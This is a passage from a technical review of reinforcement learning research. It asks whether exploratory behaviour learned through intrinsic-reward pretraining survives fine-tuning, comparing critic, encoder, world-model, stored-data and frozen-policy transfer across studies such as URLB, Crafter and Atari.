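These figures don't measure how much of a drive remains after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the intrinsic return of an agent trained only on the task, so we can't tell how much of the remaining return comes from pretraining. RND's reward can't be negative, so even a motionless quadruped earns some of it. A quadruped learning to run will get into many unfamiliar positions because running requires them.

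If a task-only agent earned a share b of the pretraining return, and the pretrained agent earned x, then the part that pretraining accounts for would be

$$\frac{x-b}{1-b}$$

If b were 0.4 for every task, the result would be 10 percent for walking and 57 percent for standing. If b were 0.5 for walking, the pretrained agent would earn less novelty reward than an agent never trained for novelty. Measuring b would require only a few more runs, using the same RND networks to score agents that started from random weights.

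Even this comparison would not show why the pretrained agent received more RND reward. A quadruped whose old gait has broken down may flail into positions that get a high RND reward without exploring usefully. The result also depends on whether the RND predictor keeps training during fine-tuning. If it does, the reward falls even for an agent whose behaviour hasn't changed.

### A memory of past behaviour

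Zhao and colleagues took the measurements to test a memory module they call Self-Reference. They started from the claim, already made for a method called Behavior Transfer, that fine-tuning quickly overwrites exploratory skills. At every step, a small network chooses a state to look up. The module then finds the ten most similar states in a store of past experience and passes them to the actor and critic, along with the states that followed them. The replay buffer is empty when fine-tuning begins, but the memory still contains experience from pretraining.

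The table below compares the RND agents with and without the module. The intrinsic return and KL divergence are the measurements described above, and the task scores are from the end of fine-tuning, with eight seeds.

| Task | Intrinsic return, without → with memory | KL divergence, without → with memory | Task score, without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.46 → 0.59 | 18.9 → 16.9 | 905 → 835 |
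| Jump | 0.55 → 0.66 | 17.5 → 17.1 | 756 → 775 |
| Run | 0.59 → 0.64 | 18.9 → 15.9 | 521 → 608 |
| Stand | 0.74 → 0.68 | 18.3 → 18.3 | 921 → 950 |

With the module, the agents kept more of their intrinsic return on three tasks but less on the standing task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that showing an agent its old behaviour reduces unlearning. They suggest that this partly explains why the module improves task scores, and note that the module gave no significant gain to agents without pretraining.

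However, scores did not improve most on the tasks where agents kept more of their exploration. The module preserved more intrinsic return on walking than on any other task, but the walking score fell, by less than two standard errors. It preserved less on standing, where the score rose. The agents with the module had also used it during pretraining, when it probably helped them explore, so they started fine-tuning with a different policy. Four tasks are too few to rule out a benefit from preserved exploration, but the better scores may come from better pretraining instead.

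Even if the module preserves exploration, this isn't evidence of a drive to explore. The agent receives examples of its earlier behaviour at every step, and training can teach it to follow or ignore them. An experimenter could find out how much of the exploration comes from the weights alone by emptying the memory after fine-tuning and measuring the intrinsic return again.

### Unlearning before the task has taught anything

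The calculation at the junction used the true gap D, but most agents rely on a critic's estimate of it. Just after the switch to a task reward, this estimate can be wrong enough to remove exploration that the task needs.

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, saw this in Crafter, a 2D game resembling Minecraft. Their method, ELLM, prompts a language model with a description of the current scene to generate sensible goals, then rewards the agent the first time it achieves each goal in an episode. The researchers also pretrained agents with RND and APT for comparison. They then fine-tuned the agents on seven tasks, such as placing a crafting table or attacking a cow.

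Fine-tuning worked poorly after every kind of pretraining. The agents often quickly unlearned all their useful behaviour, including moving around to interact with objects. Du and colleagues suspect this happens because the frequency and size of rewards differ between the two phases. When an agent's usual actions suddenly earn much less reward than it expects, training makes those actions less likely.

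The agents use DQN, so they usually take the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose that after pretraining, walking to the next tree has an estimated value of 5.0 and standing still has 4.5, and that neither earns any task reward at first. The agent keeps walking, so training lowers the estimate for walking. Once that estimate drops below 4.5, the agent stands still, because training has not yet corrected the equally outdated estimate for standing still. If the task requires a tree, the agent has abandoned a behaviour it needs.

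In the earlier formula, the estimated gap is positive although the true gap is negative. So if exploration disappears early in fine-tuning, that is weak evidence about whether the task favours it.

Du and colleagues tried four remedies: a lower learning rate, freezing the early layers of the network, rescaling the task reward to match the pretraining reward, and starting with fewer random actions. Each helped somewhat, but they also made the agents learn more slowly or end up with a worse policy than agents trained from scratch. Du and colleagues got better results by training a new agent and using the frozen pretrained policy only to suggest some of the new agent's exploratory actions.

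The problem was much smaller in Housekeep, a simulated home where the agent has to put misplaced objects where they belong. The pretraining reward came from a language model's answers about where each object should go, and the fine-tuning reward came from people's judgements. These rewards are similar, and most ELLM agents' performance dipped only slightly at the switch. However, performance dropped consistently for a version that received the suggested goals as an input. Du and colleagues suggest that changing any one goal altered the encoding of the whole list, so the agent had to relearn what its input meant.

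One of the Crafter tasks could have revealed a leftover preference for variety. It required the agent to chop four trees in a row, whereas pretraining had rewarded chopping a tree only once per episode. An agent that kept this preference might chop one tree and then do something else. The study reports success rates on this task but not what the unsuccessful agents did, so a preference for variety is only one possible cause of failure.

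### Matching the scale of the two rewards

In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Levine (2024) address the mismatch in size between the intrinsic and task rewards. During pretraining, they subtract a running mean from the intrinsic reward and divide the result by a running standard deviation. They do the same to the task reward during fine-tuning. Both rewards then have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, which prevents a sudden shift in the critic's targets.

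Suppose the office robot's critic learned values near 100 in pretraining, as in the earlier APT example with γ at 0.99. In the new task, the robot earns 1 per delivery and makes one delivery every 100 steps, so the correct values are near 1. The critic's estimates must fall by about 99 before differences between actions stand out. After matching, the average reward is 0 in both phases, so typical values are also about 0. The reward for a delivery becomes about 9.9, and the reward for every other step becomes about −0.1.

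In an experiment with four seeds, Kim and colleagues found that matching prevented a drop at the start of fine-tuning and led to much better final results on tasks with frequent rewards, such as making the walker or the half cheetah run. This supports the idea that the size of the reward can cause early unlearning. But the experiment did not measure exploration. Pretraining used only stored data, and it taught the agent many skills instead of rewarding it for novelty. Kim and colleagues then chose the skill that best fitted the task, so fine-tuning began with a policy that was already suitable.

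They also left matching out for tasks with rare rewards, which include most of the Crafter tasks, so their result doesn't show that matching would have solved the problem there. Du and colleagues' manual rescaling suggests that it would have helped only partly. Matching also changes the size of the rewards without changing which states earn them. If the critic learned during pretraining to rank the archive above the mailroom, it still does so when fine-tuning starts. When episodes can end early, an agent might also learn to end them sooner, because every step without a delivery now carries a penalty of 0.1. The original reward gave it no reason to do this.

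### When the early drop has another cause

Old value estimates can't explain every early drop in performance. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, some agents kept their pretrained actor but started fine-tuning with a new critic, and their performance still fell sharply.

The study used four pretrained models. Each computes an input vector z from the task reward, and z selects the starting policy from the model's family of policies. The study then compared two ways of improving this policy. One updates all of the actor's millions of weights, and the other freezes them and adjusts only the few hundred numbers in z.

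Updating the whole actor caused a much larger early drop than adjusting z. Agents using one model, which controls a simulated humanoid, completely unlearned their behaviour within a few steps and did not recover quickly. Earlier intrinsic rewards could not have inflated the critic's values, because these agents had a new critic. But a new critic can still damage the policy, because the actor starts following its estimates while they are close to arbitrary. Collecting some experience with the unchanged policy before the first update did not remove the problem. Agents recovered faster when the critic learned corrections to the pretrained value estimates instead of learning all values from scratch.

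Adjusting only z did not always prevent a drop either. ReLA, one of the paper's two new methods, learns a small correction to the pretrained critic and uses it to improve z. Its performance still fell sometimes, mainly in a task where a point moves through a maze. The drops coincided with large, rapid changes in z. The other method, LoLA, tries several nearby values of z, compares the rewards that follow and moves towards the better ones. It trains no critic, and its average performance rose steadily with every model. After 20 episodes it had improved by about 10 percent on the simpler simulated bodies and 40 percent on the humanoid. But LoLA needs to restart the simulation from any state it has visited, which is seldom possible with a physical robot.

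These results all concern task performance. The policies that the researchers fine-tuned were not exploring for the sake of exploring, even though an RND agent had collected the training data for three of the four models. The study is still relevant to exploration because it separates two ways a behaviour can disappear. If fine-tuning changes only z, an office robot that stops wandering keeps its weights, and restoring the old z would bring the wandering back, whereas if fine-tuning changes the weights, the policy that wandered may no longer exist.

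## What the value function, features, world model and stored data carry over

Besides the old actor, fine-tuning can start with the critic, the encoder, a world model or the recorded experience from pretraining. Of these four, the critic is the only one that was trained only to rank states by intrinsic reward. The other three affect later behaviour by limiting what the new agent can tell apart, predict or learn from.

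### The critic

A critic trained on intrinsic reward keeps predicting intrinsic return until new targets correct it. Suppose the office robot stands at a junction and γ is 0.9. During pretraining it received an intrinsic reward of 1 per step in the archive and 0.8 per step in the mailroom, so the critic values the turn to the archive at 10 and the turn to the mailroom at 8. The task now gives a reward of 1 for a delivery in the mailroom, which ends the episode, and nothing for staying in the archive. The correct values are therefore 0 for the archive and 1 for the mailroom.

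Let each update move an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The archive's target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it still includes the old estimate of what comes next. The mailroom's target is just 1, because nothing follows a delivery. The new estimates are

$$10+0.1\,(9-10)=9.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8+0.1\,(1-8)=7.3$$

After the robot's successful delivery, the critic's value estimate for the archive exceeds its estimate for the mailroom by 2.6, up from 2. If later updates follow the same pattern, the archive's estimate will shrink by 1 percent per update and take about 230 updates to fall below 1. In a task where episodes don't end early, the mailroom's target would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the gap would narrow only to 1.88.

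The robot's visits to the archive come from a wrong forecast that experience will correct, though an observer could mistake them for a drive. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* reports that loading the pretrained critic made results systematically worse across the intrinsic rewards tested. The paper attributes this to the difference in scale and value between intrinsic and task rewards, and its method always starts with a new critic.

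Recent work suggests that a critic can transfer badly even if the reward stays the same. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), Dong, Polonsky and colleagues gave agents the same imitation-trained policy on six simulated manipulation tasks, with either a critic pretrained on task data or a random one. The pretrained critic helped little, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Dong and colleagues argue that it had learned the value of acting like the old policy, not the values of a better policy, which fine-tuning needs. A critic from reward-free pretraining has this problem and also estimates values for the wrong reward.

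*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with a critic pretrained on 64 robot tasks. On unseen scenes and objects, the pretrained critic started well ahead of a new one, lost its lead within one round of training and then fell behind, possibly because it had lost plasticity.

By contrast, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that loading a critic along with the actor improved learning more, on average, than loading the actor alone. Its pretraining relied on an expert policy for the task, so the critic probably started with roughly correct value estimates. Eysenbach and colleagues' DIAYN critic also helped, in a case where the skill reward happened to resemble the task reward.

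### Features

An encoder determines which differences the other networks can easily use, but it doesn't rank rooms or actions. When the robot presses the button that lights a red or a green lamp at random, ICM's encoder should register whether a lamp is on, because the robot controls that, but it tends to drop the colour, which is random. If the task is to deliver parcels only when the lamp is green, a new actor can't learn the rule until fine-tuning has changed the encoder.

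Features also matter during pretraining, because many intrinsic rewards are calculated from them. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in one kind of agent. APT and Proto-RL both reward distance from neighbouring states, but the agent's average gain was −1.7 percent with a version of APT and 25.8 percent with Proto-RL. The two differ in how they learn features and in how they sample states for comparison. The software prevented the intrinsic reward from altering the world model directly, so any effect of the features must have come through the experience the agent collected.

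A plain prediction-error reward using the world model's own features gave an average gain of 17.7 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for ICM, so more elaborate features were not always better.

### A world model

If a world model predicts that pushing the west door opens it, that prediction is equally useful to a robot that has to enter the west wing and to one that has to stay out. But the prediction is reliable only if the robot has pushed that door or similar ones.

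*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that uses its world model to decide where to explore. Its intrinsic reward is the disagreement among five small networks that predict the encoding of the next image. Since this reward doesn't depend on the real outcome, the agent can compute it along imagined trajectories. It trains an exploration actor and critic on those trajectories, acts in the real environment, and improves the model with the new data.

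Suppose the five networks agree about the corridor but disagree by 0.4 about what lies behind the west door. With γ at 0.9, a step into the corridor is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the robot learns to cross the familiar corridor to reach a door it has never opened. An agent that computes novelty only after a visit would first have to go through the door by chance. In the experiments, a version that could plan only one step beyond recorded states performed worse.

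When exploration ends, the method keeps the world model and the data but not the exploration actor. Given a reward function, it labels the recorded states with task rewards and trains a network to predict those rewards. A new actor and critic then learn the task on trajectories generated by the world model.

The new policy may still head for unexplored rooms, either because the task rewards it or because the model is wrong. For example, a reward predictor with no data from the west wing may wrongly predict a high reward there. A robot that goes there because of this error is acting on a mistaken prediction of task reward, even though its behaviour resembles curiosity.

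Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images. Without any practice on the task, the new policies performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent of the same design that had received task reward throughout. In another test, they trained a world model on data from a half cheetah learning to run forwards. Policies trained in this model to run backwards or flip did only about as well as policies based on random exploration, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all four running and flipping tasks.

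Exploration also leaves gaps in the world model. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* measured how much fine-tuning changed a model's predictions along near-optimal trajectories. On tasks where the predictions changed more, planning with the original model tended to achieve a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's planning performance (correlation −0.62).

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes discarding the exploration policy as normal practice in model-based work with reward-free pretraining. *InDRiVE* is an exception that freezes the world model, starts the driving policy from the exploration policy, and trains on the task for only 10,000 steps. Exploratory habits could easily survive such short training, and they would be in the actor.

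### Which parts are worth loading

The pixel-based version of URLB allows a direct comparison. The table shows normalised scores, in percent, after the usual fine-tuning. The reference scores for agents with and without a world model differ slightly.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No pretraining, no world model | 17.7 |
| No pretraining, world model | 28.2 |
| Disagreement pretraining, no world model | 39.0 |
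| Plan2Explore | 76.6 |
| Plan2Explore with selective loading | 83.1 |
| The same, plus a planner that searches the model at each step | 88.9 |
| The same, with a different intrinsic reward | 93.6 |

Selective loading keeps the world model, discards the critic, and keeps the actor for the walker and quadruped but not for the arm. The gain of 6.5 points from this step alone is suggestive at best, given margins of 3.5 and 2.0 points. The parts were chosen using a larger test across all the intrinsic rewards in the study, with results shown as plots. Loading the world model helped most. Adding the actor helped a little on the walker and a lot on the quadruped, but lowered scores on the arm.

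The researchers then varied the size of the area where the arm earns reward. The pretrained actor hurt performance more when the area was smaller. In videos, exploration policies often moved the arm far from its starting position and away from the target, while a random policy stayed nearby and found the target more easily.

This behaviour helps explain why scores on the arm fell after longer pretraining, since it is what one would expect from a leftover tendency that reduces task reward. However, the evidence comes from visual inspection of the search for the target, so it doesn't show whether the arm still wandered off after finding the target many times.

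Agents with a world model also generally scored higher the longer they were pretrained, for all three families of intrinsic reward. The researchers believe agents without one did worse because every part those agents load depends on the intrinsic reward. The two kinds of agent also use different learning algorithms, so this comparison can't prove that explanation.

### When the old policy helps

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, viewed the old policy more favourably. They pretrained two agents with RND, then fine-tuned them on task reward alone. One is a model-based variant of MuZero, which searches a tree of imagined actions before each move. The other shares much of the first agent's architecture but learns without a model.

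Their main test was Crafter, the game in which Du and colleagues saw rapid unlearning. Crafter generates a new world for each episode and gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements. The score combines success rates over all of fine-tuning, with extra weight for rare achievements, while the reward is measured at the end, after 1 million steps.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Score | Final reward |
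|---|---|---|---|
| With model | With model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With model | Without model | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without model | With model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Without model | Without model | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Of the two agents fine-tuned without a model, the one with model-based pretraining had the higher score but the lower final reward. This could be because it started with more varied behaviour and then lost it, or because the score gives extra weight to rare achievements.

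Walker and colleagues next loaded the parts of the best agent step by step. Adding the reward and value outputs to the encoder made no difference, but adding the policy improved results, and adding the dynamics model improved them further. MuZero uses the policy to guide which actions its search considers, so a pretrained policy can direct the search before the agent has learned anything about the task.

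Crafter rewards an agent for trying many different things, so this result is easy to explain as useful exploration. On URLB's arm tasks, where reward comes from staying in one small area, loading the old policy hurt performance. The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their advice on loading the policy suggests.

MuZero's world model is also less neutral than Dreamer's, because during pretraining it learned to predict the RND reward, the values based on that reward and the actions its search preferred. Its internal states may therefore favour details that predict novelty, and the ablation can't separate the effect of those details from that of general knowledge of the game.

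The benefits were smaller in other environments. In RoboDesk, a simulated desk with the same objects in both phases, pretraining sped up learning but did not improve the final result. In Meta-World, where a robot arm encountered new objects during fine-tuning, the model-based agent had a small lead for only about the first 20 million of 85 million frames, so knowing how its own arm moves was apparently not enough to give it a lasting advantage.

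### A new policy in an old model

Keller and colleagues compared agents without reusing the old policy. They kept the world model and the replay buffer but gave every agent a new task actor, critic and reward predictor. These trained for 5,000 updates inside the frozen model. The agent then began to practise the task and update the model as well.

In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best agent had explored with the *Never Give Up* reward. After 500,000 steps of task practice it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Of the rewards discussed earlier, *Never Give Up* seemed the most likely to produce a lasting search procedure in the actor. That actor was not kept here, but the experience it had collected still helped a great deal, so good results after pretraining with an exploration reward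 don't require the exploratory behaviour to persist.

More training inside the world model sometimes harmed later learning. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates. For the walker with camera images, more updates improved both the initial policy and its later learning. In Craftax, they improved the initial policy only up to 50,000 updates and made later learning worse. The suggested reason is that the model predicts familiar situations well but misses the steps needed for further progress, and the policy becomes restricted to what the model already covers. If so, the new policy explores too little, however much the earlier policy explored.

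### Keeping only the data

At the extreme, the new agent inherits stored data but no weights. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) calls one such procedure ExORL. An agent explores without a task, usually for 1 million steps, and the software stores each state, action and next state. A task's reward function then labels every stored step, and a new policy learns from the labelled data without acting in the environment.

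Suppose the office data include one step from the corridor into the archive and one into the mailroom. For a mail task, the reward labels are 0 for the archive step and 1 for the mailroom step. For an archive inspection, they are reversed. The same recordings therefore produce opposite policies, and the labels don't depend on how often the old robot chose each room.

When an agent learns from fixed data, its critic may overrate actions that the data don't contain, and the agent can't try them to correct the error. Several algorithms counter this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by lowering uncertain value estimates. Yarats and colleagues compared three of these with TD3, an ordinary actor-critic method that has no such protection. TD3 usually did best on exploratory data, probably because varied data leave fewer actions whose values the critic has to guess.

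Coverage mattered in several ways:

- For the walker, exploratory data gave on average 106 percent better results over four tasks than data from an agent trained only to stand.
- In mixed datasets, 25 percent exploratory data was nearly as good as 100 percent for learning a new task with TD3.
- Results suffered when the researchers discarded the early part of the recordings. This fits Lee and colleagues' argument that a whole run covers more than its last policy.
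- Larger datasets, up to 10 million steps, generally gave better walker policies, whereas URLB's agents often gained nothing from longer pretraining.

On the arm, data from random actions beat data from every exploration method. The exploring agents had spent much of their time in positions outside the workspace that earned little reward. So excessive exploration, which makes the old actor a poor starting point, can also hurt a new policy trained only on the stored data, by filling that data with low-reward positions.

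With TD3, the old policy's preferences are gone and only its coverage still shapes the result. Other learning rules can preserve more of the old behaviour. Behavioural cloning copies recorded actions whatever their labels, so it would reproduce the old wandering, and methods that keep the policy close to the data bring some of it back. Coverage can also produce behaviour that looks like a habit. If every recorded trip to the mailroom went through the archive, the new robot will probably go that way too, because it has no data on another route. Adding recordings of the direct route and retraining should remove the detour.

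## Pretrained policies kept fixed as explorers and skills

A designer who wants exploration to outlast fine-tuning can freeze a copy of the pretrained policy and train a second network on the task reward. The copy explores the same way throughout training because its weights never change, so the persistence of this behaviour is not evidence of a drive to explore. It is more informative to measure how much the second network uses the copy when it does not have to.

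### Flights and an extra action

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, called their version of this design Behavior Transfer. They proposed it because ordinary fine-tuning sped up learning but quickly discarded the policy's exploratory behaviour. For each Atari game, they pretrained a policy for up to 16 billion frames with the *Never Give Up* reward, which doesn't fade. The agent acts once every four frames, so this is up to 4 billion steps, or 2,000 times URLB's longest pretraining. Before receiving any task reward, the policies had a median score of 82 across 57 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human reference score. In five games they did no better than random.

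A new network with its own weights learns the value of each action in the task. The agent also uses the pretrained policy in two ways.

The first is a flight, a stretch of steps during which the frozen policy has full control. At each step there is a small chance that a flight begins, and its length n is random, with probability

$$P(n)=\frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

About 61 percent of flights last a single step, 6 percent last ten steps or more, and 0.6 percent last at least 100. This pattern of many short moves and a few very long ones comes from models of how animals forage. Most flights would hardly affect the office robot, but the longest 0.6 percent would be long enough to take it out of the mailroom, down the corridor and round the archive. Random noise on single actions would almost never produce such a trip.

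The second is an extra action that follows the frozen policy for one step. The network learns the value of this action from task reward, as it does for every other action. If the frozen policy chooses to turn left, the return that follows trains the value estimates for both the extra action and turning left. Apart from occasional random choices, the agent uses the extra action only when it has the highest estimated value, whereas flights start regardless of value.

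The table shows median scores after 5 billion frames of training with task reward. The baseline is R2D2, an agent that has a recurrent memory and learns action values. One variant explores by repeating a random action for a random number of steps.

| Agent | All 57 games | Six games that are hard to explore |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 490 | 32 |
| R2D2 with repeated random actions | 418 | 104 |
| Behavior Transfer, *Never Give Up* policy | 539 | 193 |
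| Behavior Transfer, RND policy | 572 | 145 |

The frozen policy helps most where exploration is hard. Some of that gain has little to do with what the policy learned, since repeating random actions alone tripled the baseline's score on the six hard games. Campos and colleagues say their version of the action-repeating variant does worse than the original, so repetition may explain a larger share of the gain.

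An ablation on a subset of 12 games removed each part in turn. The full method had a median score of 368, compared with 196 for R2D2. Removing either the extra action or the flights lowered the median to 224. Each part alone therefore added 28 points over R2D2, while the two together added 172. A plausible reason is that a long flight finds a distant reward and the extra action then lets the agent retrace the route before it has learned the individual moves. But a single game can shift a median over 12 games substantially, and each result averages only three random seeds.

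Longer pretraining helped in Montezuma's Revenge, even when the frozen policy's own score had stopped rising. It made no difference in Pong, where random exploration is enough. On URLB, longer pretraining often lowered scores. The setups differ in reward, tasks and scale. They also differ in how much a bad pretrained policy can hurt, because a URLB agent starts from that policy and has to unlearn it, while a learner that keeps the policy frozen can ignore it.

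### Why the learner stopped using the old policy

In ten games, Campos and colleagues tracked how often the new network chose the extra action. Its use peaked early in training and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen policy scores many points over a whole episode but makes many exploratory moves between scores, which lowers the discounted return.

The office robot shows how this could happen. Suppose the frozen policy tours the building and reaches the mailroom after 60 steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for the delivery is worth 0.55 at the start, far more than a new learner could earn by itself. Later the learner finds a direct route of ten steps, worth 0.90. If deferring once to the frozen policy now takes it one step towards the archive and one step back, the delivery is worth 0.89, which is only slightly less but enough that deferring is no longer the best action.

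In ordinary fine-tuning, an agent may stop exploring because exploring does not increase its reward on the task, or because learning something else has overwritten the behaviour. This result separates the two causes, because the old policy stayed intact and the agent could select it with a single action throughout. The agent still used it less as the new policy got better at the task. The early peak in its use is best read as useful exploration, and the decline fits the earlier calculation of how a preference that lowers reward fades.

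However, use of the extra action is an imperfect measure of exploration. Where the frozen policy chooses well, the extra action and the equivalent ordinary action have nearly the same value, so the new network may pick either. Use of the extra action could therefore show the same decline whether the network had copied the frozen policy exactly or abandoned it. Counting how often the two policies choose the same action would distinguish these cases. The flights also continue at their set rate during training, so wide coverage in the late training data would not be evidence of what the new network has learned. Measuring that requires running the network with both the flights and the extra action switched off.

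### Games with misleading rewards

Exploration tends to earn points in Atari games, so the frozen policies might have helped only because they already played well. Campos and colleagues therefore changed the rewards in two games. In Ms Pacman, the agent earned points only for eating vulnerable ghosts. In Hero, it earned 1,000 points for each miner it rescued. In the harder versions, the agent lost 10 points for each dot it ate in Ms Pacman and 300 for each wall it blew up in Hero.

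These penalties steer a learner away from its goal. Catching four ghosts in succession earns 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,000 points, so a route that loses 500 points by crossing 50 dots still gains 2,500 overall. But the agent loses the 500 points first, and until it has caught a ghost, moving through the maze looks like a mistake to it. In Hero, reaching a miner yields a net gain of 100 points even with three walls on the way.

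The frozen policies often scored very low or below zero under these rules, but Behavior Transfer still outperformed the baselines. It used one pretrained policy per game for the original rewards and both altered versions. The pretrained policy helped by reaching useful places in the game rather than by earning points itself.

In the altered games, an agent crossing a field of dots gives up reward at every step, but the crossing increases its total reward over the episode. An observer who looked only at the individual steps could easily mistake this for a lasting drive to explore. Evidence that exploration reduces reward has to come from total return, and from a learner that has had time to discover the alternatives.

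### Loading the old weights as well

Behavior Transfer can be combined with ordinary weight loading, since the new network can start as a copy of the frozen one and then train freely. Campos and colleagues compared starting from random weights, from all the pretrained weights, and from all the pretrained weights except those in the output layers, which turn the network's internal state into action values.

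| Weights loaded | Median, 57 games | Mean, 57 games | Median, six hard games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 1,743 | 32 |
| All but the output layers | 669 | 2,021 | 109 |
| All | 508 | 2,359 | 105 |
| None, with Behavior Transfer | 539 | 2,262 | 193 |
| All but the output layers, with Behavior Transfer | 626 | 1,967 | 200 |
| All, with Behavior Transfer | 530 | 2,467 | 168 |

Loading all the weights gave a lower median score than leaving out the output layers, with or without the frozen policy. It gave a higher mean score, but a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. Loading all the weights also seems riskier, since at the 10th percentile of games, agents without Behavior Transfer scored 60 with all weights loaded, 92 with none and 105 with all but the output layers.

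Campos and colleagues suggest that pretrained features are more robust than a whole policy to a mismatch between pretraining and the task. Outdated value estimates could also explain the result. R2D2 has no separate actor, so its output layers hold both the old action preferences and the old estimates of intrinsic return. The comparison can't show whether the old behaviour or the outdated values hurt performance.

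Transferring the pretrained network without its output layers still tripled the score on the hard games, although the new agent began with random action values. The agent kept the pretrained image features and the recurrent memory, which may already have been good at tracking where the agent had been. Adding the frozen policy raised the score a good deal further.

### A fixed term in the action scores

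Behavior Transfer switches between two policies. Change-based exploration transfer, or C-BET, blends them at every step. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, wanted an agent to learn in some environments what is worth trying in others, such as picking up keys. Their intrinsic reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{N(s')+N(c)}$$

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has caused this kind of change in its surroundings. If the robot has been in a state four times, reaching it by a change it has caused once earns 1/5. Reaching it by a change it has caused 200 times earns 1/204.

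Since this reward would otherwise fade to zero, the software resets each count at random, with a probability of 0.001 per step. Parisi and colleagues argue against resetting counts at the start of every episode. Suppose an agent can enter either a dead end or a loop of two rooms. If only visits are counted, four steps in the loop give a total reward of 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, and four in the dead end give 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼, or about 2.08. If every episode starts from zero, the best policy never enters the dead end. If counts usually carry over between episodes, the loop's rewards shrink and the dead end eventually gives more.

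After pretraining, the exploration policy assigns a score f_i to each action. C-BET freezes these scores and adds those of a new task network, f_e:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(f_i(s,a)+f_e(s,a)\right)\propto\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)\,e^{f_e(s,a)}$$

The result has the same form as the penalised policy of Ying and colleagues. However, their penalty limits how far the agent can depart from its old behaviour, while f_e can grow until it cancels f_i completely.

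At the junction in the earlier calculation, the log-odds of wandering were 3.89, a probability of 0.98. If that 3.89 is frozen, the task network has to learn −3.89 to bring the probability down to 0.5. The gradient depends only on the sum of the two terms, so in that simplified setting this takes as many steps as before. Freezing the term therefore doesn't make a habit that reduces reward last longer where the agent gets practice, but deleting the task network brings the wandering back in full. The old preference could also reappear in an unfamiliar place, where the task network may contribute little.

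Parisi and colleagues mention that a designer can multiply f_i by a factor that shrinks over time if exploration conflicts with the task. This could backfire where the exploration is useful. If the task rewards looking into rooms and the frozen term already produces that behaviour 98 percent of the time, the task network receives almost no gradient to learn it. Halving the frozen term would then lower the probability to about 88 percent, and removing it would lower the probability to 50 percent, unless the task network learned the behaviour as the term shrank.

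Their main tests kept the term fixed. They pretrained agents in three small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls, then moved them to ten tasks, most of them in new kinds of environment. In most of the tasks, C-BET agents started close to the best possible performance. Agents pretrained with RND or prediction error generally did worse than agents that learned each task from scratch with the same reward as a bonus, so the frozen policy hindered them. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the simple, predictable worlds, where prediction errors vanish before the policy learns to explore.

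In the largest set of rooms, the C-BET exploration policy sometimes reached the goal by itself, but no agent learned the task. The researchers attribute this to the task network, whose random initial scores disturbed the exploration policy when added to it. Freezing a pretrained policy's weights therefore does not guarantee that the agent keeps its behaviour.

In a separate test in realistic 3D apartments, with no task network, the frozen policy visited more than twice as many places in unseen apartments as any alternative, so it had learned something more general than a memorised route. But the test had no task reward that could conflict with exploration. Parisi and colleagues warn that an object that attracted the agent in pretraining may be dangerous later, and that a self-driving car cannot be allowed to run people over out of curiosity.

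### Saving behaviours before curiosity replaces them

Both designs keep one policy, usually the last. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) examined the earlier policies. They trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each, rewarding them for transitions that a forward model predicted badly.

The first robot was an arm with two cubes in a bin. It soon pushed the cubes around and used the bin's sloping walls to help pick them up. After about 15,000 episodes, it preferred the red cube and lifted it for sustained periods. At around 40,000 episodes it carried cubes out of the workspace, at around 70,000 it balanced them on edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once. The second robot, a small humanoid, spent about 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then stumbled back and forth, began swinging its arms to take longer steps, and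 learned to catch itself and sit down. At around 55,000 episodes, it went back to walking, with quick turns and backward leaps.

Training on the curiosity reward itself overwrote these behaviours, because they earned less reward once the forward model could predict them. Some later returned in altered form, such as balancing with bent knees.

The remedy was to save the policy every 100 episodes. A new policy with random initial weights then trained to lift the red cube, using five frozen snapshots as auxiliary skills. Snapshots from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 helped substantially, about as much as hand-designed practice rewards for reaching and moving the cube. Earlier snapshots were less useful, so the benefit depended on which snapshots were used. However, the curious arm was already lifting the red cube during part of the period from episode 10,000 to 30,000, so the experiment is better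 evidence for reusing a skill than for the value of exploratory behaviour in general.

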